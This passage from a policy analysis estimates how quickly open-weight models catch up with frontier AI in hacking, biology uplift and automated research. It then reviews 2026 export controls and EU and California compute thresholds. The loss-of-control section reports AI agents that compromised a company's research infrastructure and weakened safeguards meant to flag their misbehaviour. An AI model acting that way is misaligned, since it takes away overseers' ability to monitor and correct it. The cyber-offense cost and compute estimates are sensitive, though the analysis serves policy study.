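| Zero Energy | a network that security reviewers checked for known ways in and found none | finished none of 12 attempts | finished none of 12 attempts |

A successful attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, the average cost per break-in, including failures, is about $140 on the first range ($42 ÷ 0.3) and $420 on the second. The real figures could be higher, since a failed attempt can use its whole budget of 200 million tokens.

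Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks, so the testers had no safeguards to get around. This is surprising because Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities before release, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. Either the reduction was small or it affected skills that these ranges don't test. A stronger reduction would be welcome but might not last, since anyone with the weights can train the model further.

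The lag depends on which Mythos release it is measured from. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service about four and a half months after the release of Mythos 5 on June 9, and published the weights on November 4, almost five months after that release. The wait for weights was nearly seven months if measured from April 7, when selected organizations received Mythos Preview. That is probably the better figure for those organizations, because the two Mythos models are so similar.

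The lag has stayed roughly the same since July, but the capability that open-weight models reach at the end of it has grown a great deal. They may already have passed the fixed level for small networks that only follow baseline guidance. Closed frontier models are still ahead on better-protected networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027.

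### How far to trust the ranges

None of the ranges has active defenders, so the model loses nothing by setting off alarms. Both Doing Life ranges contain a route that the designers built in, and none of the three ranges includes cloud services, which many companies depend on. A 30% success rate on such a network therefore doesn't mean that 30% of attacks on similar real companies would succeed. It also doesn't prove that the model would cause damage in practice, and the release of GPT-5.5 caused no obvious cyber catastrophe.

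These weaknesses matter less for estimating the lag. Both models are tested on the same undefended network, so comparing them is still fair unless one is much better at avoiding detection.

The small number of attempts affects everything. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and with 2 in 10 from about 3% to 56%. "Comparable" is a fair description, but the test could easily miss a twofold difference in either direction. The failures on Zero Energy are also less conclusive than they look. The highest success rate that would still produce 12 failures in a row at least 5% of the time is:

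1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

AISI concludes that neither model can break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. But twelve attempts are too few to rule out an occasional success, and one success may be enough for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts.

Other features of the tests make open-weight models look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands. AISI did not tune the models or their tools for hacking in its July study, and says this probably led it to slightly underestimate the models' abilities. A serious attacker would tune both, and could also train the published weights further for hacking. Token limits lower the measured performance of both closed and open-weight models. In AISI's May tests, performance on the ranges was probably still improving at 100 million tokens.

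The lag of four to seven months is better supported than any claim about what these models would do to a real, defended company. Three groups of testers found similar lags using different tests, although Epoch AI's index includes some of AISI's results and so isn't fully independent.

### Whether dangerous cyber capability needs large compute

The first developer to reach a new level of capability still seems to need a lot of compute. The jumps of April 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest users of compute.

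Developers who follow the frontier need less compute to match it. Pretraining Kimi K3 took perhaps 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Kimi K3.1 Pro then had substantially more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The total would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 US order only if post-training used more than four times as much compute as pretraining, which is possible but unlikely. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore probably matches the cyber abilities of the June frontier with too little training compute to have been reportable under that order. It is still a large project, and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover it.

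GLM-5.3's exploitation scores more than doubled without a new base model, so an authority that looked only for big new pretraining runs would have missed the increase. Even a developer that reports everything may not be able to predict such an increase, since Zhipu AI did not expect cyber ability to grow so fast.

For people who only want to use the capability, the claim is false. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, an attempt that spends the full 200 million tokens needs roughly:

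2 × 104 billion × 200 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is less than a two-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold, though the formula leaves out the extra work of handling long texts, which could raise the figure considerably. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, the work would take about 29 H100-hours. Models often run much less efficiently than they train, so 10% may be more realistic, and the work would then take about 116 H100-hours. An attacker who buys access from a hosting company doesn't need a server.

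Compute still limits how many targets one attacker can pursue at once. But a thousand full-length attempts a month would take only about 160 H100s running at 10% of peak speed. With cooling, they would draw roughly a quarter of a megawatt, far too little for satellites to spot.

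## Which other severe risks depend on frontier-scale computing?

A hacker can do nearly all of the work on a computer. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, so a capable model removes a smaller part of the difficulty. For automated AI research and military advantage, a model's value depends heavily on what rivals have.

### Biological weapons: what a chatbot adds

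The best evidence on whether AI supplies the practical skill is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab, from June to August 2025, and set five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the methods, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

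The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). No single task showed a significant difference either.

This is good evidence against a very large benefit but weak evidence against a modest one. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

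Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of what novices lacked is easier to learn from video than from text. The novices may also have been bad at spotting wrong answers. The trial left out obstacles such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a clear success would not have shown that a novice could complete a whole project.

The models in the trial are well over a year old, and newer ones may help more. But the trial is less out of date for downloadable models. The developers had switched off their safety filters for the participants, much as a user of open weights can, and in January 2026 Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored o3, one of those models. So the result is a reasonable guide to what a novice could get from the best downloadable models of early 2026, if biological ability roughly follows general ability, but it provides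 little evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Using a model this way takes almost no compute. The heaviest user in the trial went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, that would take:

2 × 104 billion × 1.4 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed does this much work in about 50 minutes, although holding the model in memory still takes a full server. The same tokens would cost at most $56 at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the only task where the comparison was possible, participants who used more tokens per session weren't significantly more successful, so extra compute would probably not have helped them much.

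### The developers' own thresholds

Developers also judge for themselves how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's safety policy has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher threshold for help with novel weapons of these kinds. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a safety report on a new model), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold.

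Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence for the November decision. Anthropic had participants work on two research problems with Mythos 5.2, and most said that without it they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders thought reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

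Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have changed it, and doubts that this kind of test would catch a sudden jump in advance. The worry is fair because the official wording hasn't settled the matter in the past. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7 and many other models already met the higher threshold if its wording was read literally. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an update to that threshold.

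The lower threshold is also a precaution. In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached the company's equivalent threshold, while saying that it had no definitive evidence. These judgments don't contradict the trial, because a company can reasonably add safeguards before anyone has shown that a model makes a real difference in a laboratory.

Known weapons are a fixed-level risk, so if a model as capable as Opus 5.5 can help a novice, an equally capable open-weight model can too, without Anthropic's safeguards. Novel weapons are a less immediate concern for open-weight models, since Anthropic judges that even Mythos 5.2 falls short of the capability needed to help create them.

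### Specialized biological models need far less training

Some models learn biology directly from data such as protein or DNA sequences, rather than from text as chatbots do, and they are much smaller projects. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model, exceeded the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models by a factor of six.

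Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025, is larger. It has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, each of which counts as one token. The usual formula gives:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 40% of peak speed, 2,000 H100s could do this in about a month. SynBioBeta's *Evo2* (2025) reports that the project used more than 2,000 Nvidia chips for several months, so either the chips ran less efficiently or the project included a lot of other work. Even running at 40% for three months, 2,000 H100s would perform only about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

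The table compares these models with the 10²⁶ threshold for general models. The costs are for one training run, excluding experiments and salaries, and assume that H100s run at 40% of their peak speed and rent for the October price of $2.74 an hour.

| Model | Training compute | Share of 10²⁶ FLOP | Rent for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (protein shapes) | 10²⁰ FLOP | 1/1,000,000 | $190 |
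| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1/170 | $1.1 million |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1/45 | $4.2 million |
| A general model at the threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 | $190 million |

All three models are also below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and AlphaFold used a thousandth of even the 2023 order's threshold for biological models. In a later dataset, Epoch AI found that the compute used for the largest protein and DNA models was growing about 3.7-fold a year, with an interval of 2 to 6. If growth continued at that rate from Evo 2, the largest of these models would reach 10²⁶ FLOP around the start of 2028. More specialized models, such as AlphaFold, use about a tenth as much compute as the largest protein language models, and their compute use has been growing more slowly.

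A model isn't dangerous just because it took little compute to train. AlphaFold and its relatives, for example, are mainly useful for medicine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that the risk depends on what a tool can do, who can get it, and how bad the consequences of misuse would be. It rates analyzing biological data as a low risk and protein design as a moderate risk that becomes a leading concern when the user can also have the designs made.

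An expert is therefore more likely than a novice to misuse these tools, and a regulator who watches data centers will learn almost nothing about that misuse. One alternative is to regulate access. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes proposals to identify the riskiest tools, require their developers to assess them, and limit unrestricted use to researchers with relevant expertise. These measures can't recall a model whose weights are already public, such as Evo 2. Its weights take up only 80 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so one or two data-center chips can run it.

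### Automated AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. The danger is that better models speed up research, which produces still better models, until development moves faster than anyone can test or control it. OpenAI calls this recursive self-improvement. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company wrote that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

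A follow-up report in November measured how far the work had come. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures for tasks that researchers handed to AI agents:

| Task | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

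Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

With that caveat, the March column is a rough guide to what a company with models seven months behind could automate. The relative gap widens when tasks depend on one another. If a project requires three consecutive tasks of two to four hours each, and nobody steps in, the chance that all three succeed is 0.46³ ≈ 10% with October's agents and 0.23³ ≈ 1% with March's. In practice people do step in, so the older agents are more useful than these figures suggest.

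The work also takes many copies running at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or almost two agents working around the clock for each researcher. More than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The average must then be at least $3,260 (a tenth of researchers at $23,000 or more, and another 40% at $2,400 or more), so an organization with 1,000 such researchers would use over $3 million a day. $2,400 would rent about 36 H100s for a day, but OpenAI probably needs fewer chips to supply the median researcher, since its list prices cover more than hardware. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI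 is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates how fast this use has been growing.

Agents also need chips to run the experiments they propose. OpenAI's September report describes compute as a limit that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. In the November report's survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers valued a given share of their team's compute more than the same share of its staff.

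Automated research is the clearest case of a risk that depends on frontier-scale computing. A small developer can download an agent and use it to improve its own models, and it may benefit from discoveries that others publish, but it can't run thousands of agents and test their ideas in large training runs.

Training compute alone is still a poor warning sign. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR, a research group that tests how well AI can work on its own, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

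The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

### Loss of human control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct an AI system or shut it down. To cause this, a model would need to be good at long independent tasks and at avoiding detection, so the risk should appear first in the most capable models. Companies also use these models internally before releasing them, often giving them access to company code and computers. In its August risk report, Anthropic judges that known kinds of misbehavior are less likely to cause catastrophic harm in external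 use than in internal use.

OpenAI has already had smaller failures of this kind. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI. People stayed in control in both cases, but the agents had interfered with systems meant to preserve that control.

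The number of copies matters because people have to supervise them. A single agent that misbehaves can do only limited damage before somebody notices. Thousands of agents produce more work than their supervisors can read, and if they all run on the same model, they may have the same fault. The company then has to rely on other AI systems to monitor them.

People still disagree about how close this danger is. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

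Outsiders might not notice even a large change in how a company uses its chips. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure computers because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI's percentages imply that the total allocation fell by about 2%, which would be very hard to detect on a power meter.

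Open-weight models could eventually pose a similar danger. If loss of control becomes possible at some fixed level of ability, these models will reach that level some months after frontier models do, and many of the people running them will have no monitoring. Small operators would run fewer copies, an agent would have less valuable systems to compromise, and defenders would have stronger models. These differences make a catastrophe less likely than at a frontier company, though nobody has tested how much less.

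### A military or intelligence lead

A state's advantage from AI depends mostly on how its models compare with its rivals', because a model six months ahead may find weaknesses that a rival's model misses. In a small example of this, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded on the simulated network where Mythos 5 failed.

Governments can get such a lead through early access. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would go first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. The program was defensive, but an intelligence agency with the same access could have used the model for attacks in the months before a comparable open-weight model appeared.

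Scale matters because intelligence work involves so much material. Suppose an agency wants Kimi K3.1 Pro to read a billion intercepted messages a day, each 1,000 tokens long:

2 × 104 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP per day

At 10% of peak speed, this takes about 24,000 H100s, which at Abilene's ratio draw about 19 megawatts. An agency that could afford only a hundred H100s would read less than half a percent of the messages. A state that steals a frontier model's weights faces the same limit, because it avoids the cost of training but still needs the chips to run many copies.

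The agency could save a lot of compute by using a small model to filter the messages. If a model with 2.5 billion active parameters processed everything and passed on 1%, the whole job would need only about 800 H100s. Frontier-scale computing is therefore necessary only where the smaller model would miss important messages. A lead in AI also doesn't help an army that can't fit the model into its equipment and procedures, so a state with older models but better organization could have the military advantage.

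### The risks side by side

In the table, "measured" entries are based on a test, a usage record or a published description of a model, and "inferred" entries are based on a calculation or an argument. The cyber rows are based on the simulated networks. The biological rows cover only the model's contribution and exclude the laboratory.

| Risk | Compute to train | Compute to use | Is a model six months behind enough? |
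|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking a weakly defended network | about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP plus post-training (inferred) | up to about 120 H100-hours per attempt (inferred) | yes, in some attempts (measured) |
| Hacking a well-defended network | probably above 10²⁶ FLOP (inferred) | one server or more (inferred) | no, in 12 attempts on one network (measured) |
| Helping a novice make a known biological weapon | unknown; mid-2025 models gave no significant benefit (measured) | up to 1.4 million tokens per person in the trial (measured) | yes, once frontier models are good enough (inferred) |
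| Helping experts make a novel biological weapon | above today's largest runs, if Anthropic's judgment is right (inferred) | small compared with training (inferred) | not yet (inferred) |
| Misuse of a specialized biological model | 10²⁰ to a few times 10²⁴ FLOP (measured) | one or two data-center chips for Evo 2 (inferred) | yes, for a user with the right expertise (inferred) |
| Runaway automated AI research | probably above 10²⁶ FLOP (inferred) | $2,400 a day for the median OpenAI researcher (measured), plus experiments (inferred) | no; seven months earlier, agents completed half as many 2-to-4-hour tasks (measured) |
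| Loss of human control | probably above 10²⁶ FLOP at first (inferred) | many copies at once (inferred) | less likely, but not safe (inferred) |
| Military or intelligence lead | frontier-scale, or stolen weights (inferred) | hundreds to tens of thousands of H100s (inferred) | usually not against an equal rival (inferred) |

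## What do the rules in force in 2026 reach?

The main American rules on compute in force in 2026 are export controls. The federal duty to report large clusters ended when the 2023 executive order was revoked, and the 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers never became final. Export controls depend mostly on where a customer's parent company is headquartered, so they are much more relevant to a rival state seeking a military or intelligence lead than to a criminal hacker or a novice trying to make a pathogen. The European Union and California instead put duties on the developers of large models.

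### The November 2026 rule

The most important control is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It is an "interim final rule", so it binds companies immediately, although the public can comment until January 19, 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its powers under a 2018 export law to skip the usual consultation. The bureau's official press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the bureau itself, with writing the rule, which is unusual.

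The central clause requires a license to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them between or within foreign countries, if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that gives certain companies a "significant volume" of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Officials review applications case by case. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't escape the requirement by not asking.

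This clause fills a gap between the rules for buying chips and those for renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even in a third country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), however, the bureau had taken the position since 2009 that export rules did not cover the supply of cloud computing. So an exporter needed a license to send chips to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia, but the Chinese company could rent such chips from a Malaysian owner.

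Under the official text of the new rule, the license still applies to the chips, and remote access matters only as a use of them, although news reports sometimes describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. The rule therefore concerns data centers abroad. It does not add the identity check that the 2024 proposal would have required for foreign customers of data centers inside the United States. Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January. That bill would give the bureau explicit power over remote access itself, but House passage alone does not make it law.

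If a data center starts providing significant compute to companies from the listed places after its chips arrive, its owner or operator must get a license at that point. Morrison Foerster adds that this duty applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. Data centers that had such customers before November 19 have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The firm considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable.

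Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers and anyone who indirectly owns or controls those customers. This resembles a know-your-customer rule, but it is meant to establish who owns or controls the customer, not what the customer plans to do.

One exemption does depend on the type of work. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show online shoppers or social media users, need no license. The bureau reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Applying the exemption requires telling a recommender system from other AI work on the same kind of chips. The power-monitoring studies of 2026 separated training from inference, which is easier than separating one commercial AI product from another, so officials will probably have to rely on what customers declare.

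The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or stricter chip licensing.

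This may be the most useful part for compute visibility. Epoch AI's public listing does not identify the user of a Malaysian site with about 280,000 H100-equivalents. New chips for a site like that would now require either a license application, which has to name the recipient, or a report about an American company. Neither is public, so the government would learn more but outside researchers would not.

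Another clause tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on chip designers in countries that face a license requirement. Without these stricter checks, a company that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips could design its own and have a foreign factory make them.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP, the measure of chip power in US export rules:

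TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so its TPP is the same. TPP avoids the ambiguity of the 2023 order's cluster threshold, which could mean either 50,000 or 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format.

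The threshold in chips is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A Blackwell chip like those at Abilene is worth about 2.5 H100s, so about 300 of them would reach it. That is 0.6% of the chips in one Abilene building, and between 0.8% and 1.5% of the 2023 threshold for reporting a cluster. If 760 H100s spent 90 days on one training run and achieved 40% of their peak speed, they would perform:

760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

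TPP measures computing capacity, not how much computing a customer does. A customer who uses 1,000 H100s for a week is above the threshold, while one who uses 700 for two years is below it, although the second customer does about 70 times as much computing. A limit on capacity is easier to apply in advance, since an exporter can count the chips in an order but can't know how long a customer will use them.

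The servers for 760 H100s draw about one megawatt, and satellites can readily spot only sites above roughly ten megawatts. The bureau is therefore relying on contracts and ownership records rather than a project's physical size. This lets the rule reach projects too small for satellites to spot readily, but it also makes the rule depend on companies' honesty and on how well they check their customers.

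The threshold applies to the combined computing power of linked data centers. Morrison Foerster explains that sites are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. Without this clause, the threshold would measure individual buildings instead of customers' computing power, which would be a poor basis for a rule because developers can spread one training run over many sites. The official introduction refers in some places to "an entity" and in others to "companies", and the difference matters for data centers with many small Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster lists both the threshold and the method of adding up sites among the issues industry should consider commenting on.

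Early figures suggest that the rule has had an effect. Customers have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since it came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes work by the research firm of that name. The firm expects Chinese developers to do more training at home and more inference abroad. But the threshold covers both, so a large inference service for a Chinese company would also need a license.

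The same summary estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If the figure refers to IT power and the chips are about as efficient as Abilene's, that is roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 2,500 times the threshold. The estimate is secondhand and the conversion is rough, but if the result is anywhere near right, the physical movement of chips matters at least as much as remote access.

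### The January 2026 rule

Ten months earlier, the United States had made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Officials previously denied licenses for these chips by default. If the exporter meets a list of conditions, they now review the application case by case.

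To protect American supply, sales to China and Macau can't delay orders from American customers. For each product, the total computing power an exporter sells there also can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. If an exporter had shipped a million H200s to American customers, the limit would be 500,000 H200s. Because H200s have the same TPP as H100s, that is about 660 times the capacity that triggers the November rule. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims.

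The other conditions concern who will use the chips, including over the internet:

- The exporter must submit a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures, which have to keep out military, intelligence and weapons users.
- The exporter must list the intended cloud customers that are in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places: China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.
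- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that it won't pass on model weights trained on them to users whom the application did not name, unless the bureau agrees.
- The buyer must not give military, intelligence or weapons users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

The list must include customers of any size, so in principle it covers a company that rents a single chip. This makes it broader than the November rule and closer to the identity checks in the 2024 proposal. But the buyer names its intended customers when it applies, and the checks happen inside China, where American inspectors have little power. The bureau plans to confirm parts of the certifications using whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It expects only about 100 extra applications a year, few enough for officials to study each one.

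The two rules treat the same chips differently depending on where a Chinese company would use them. Under the January rule, the company could get case-by-case review for H200s shipped from the United States to its data center in China, but the same shipment to its data center in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial. This difference is hard to justify as a way to limit Chinese compute, because US officials can probably inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

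### Controls on model weights

The November rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The government never enforced that rule and in May 2025 announced plans to withdraw it. Some of its provisions survive, including the United States' claim of authority over chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination.

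The deleted provisions include the only US export control written specifically for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered "certain advanced closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. It never applied to published weights, so its removal doesn't affect anyone who downloads a model. It would have affected a company that wanted to store a frontier model's weights in a foreign data center, where theft may be easier. Under the new rules, the chips in that data center may need a license, but the model doesn't need a separate one.

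The January condition on transferring weights is therefore unusual in remaining in force. Read literally, it seems to forbid a cloud customer in China from publishing a model trained on the licensed chips, since publication gives the weights to everyone. The bureau probably did not intend this, because the text does not mention publication and US export rules generally do not restrict published information. If officials applied the condition that way, it would affect the spread of trailing capability far more than a limit on renting chips would, because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

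### Thresholds for developers

The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, count the total compute used in training. The California law took effect on January 1, 2026, and since August 2 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the EU's rules.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below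 the threshold that is just as capable as those above it.

Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork below the threshold, but get no special treatment above it. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as a developer only if its own training takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is over 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than a small group would need to adapt a published model to a narrow purpose.

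California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the same developer. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The internal-use summaries matter because satellites and power meters can't reveal an unreleased model. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

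The table applies the thresholds to models with published or estimated training compute. The third column gives the time 760 H100s would take to train each model at 40% of peak speed, so that readers can compare the capacity limit in the November rule with the totals in the other two rules.

| Model or threshold | Training compute | Time on 760 H100s | Above the EU threshold? | Above California's? |
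|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (DNA) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 84 days | no | no |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 months | no | no |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 year | | |
| Kimi K3, pretraining only | perhaps 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 years | yes | no |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 years | | |
| Grok 4 | perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 52 years | yes | yes |

The EU's threshold is lower than California's, which matters for open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably falls between the two. If it is on the European market, the EU can therefore require its developer to assess and reduce the risk of hacking, while California probably can't.

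These duties can improve a model before release and help officials know what to expect, but they don't reveal who later runs the published weights. Even a perfect assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro would not identify a user who has put the model on a rented server.

### What a provider can see

A company that supplies AI can observe its customers when they train a large model, rent chips to run one, or buy a model's answers as a service. Suppliers know very different things in each case.

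A cloud company that hosts a large training run knows who the customer is, how many chips it is using and of what type, that a fast network connects them, and how long the contract runs. The job lasts weeks or months, so there is time to ask questions. But the company usually doesn't know what data the customer is using or what abilities the model will have, and even the developer may not know the abilities. When a developer owns its chips, no separate provider can observe the run, so officials depend on the developer's reports.

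Someone who rents chips to run a downloaded model reveals much less. The provider knows the name on the account, the means of payment, and how many chips the customer uses and when. It normally doesn't inspect the customer's files, for good reasons of privacy and commercial secrecy, so it may not know which model is running or be able to tell a hacker's server from a hospital's. Eight H100s have about 1% of the TPP that triggers the November rule, and a newer eight-chip server would have only about 4% even if each of its chips counted as four H100s.

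A company that sells a model as a service receives the requests and produces the answers, so it can refuse a request, notice a pattern over weeks or close an account. Seeing what customers ask can also lead it to suspect that they are copying its model, as in Anthropic's accusations of distillation. In those cases, a chip rental company would have seen only ordinary use.

This advantage depends on the provider's willingness to monitor how customers use the model. Some hosting companies promise not to store customers' data, and several companies can offer the same open-weight model under different policies. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks in the UK's tests, so a host that wanted to block such work would have to add its own filters. Monitoring also reduces the privacy of ordinary customers, whose requests may include medical records or company secrets.

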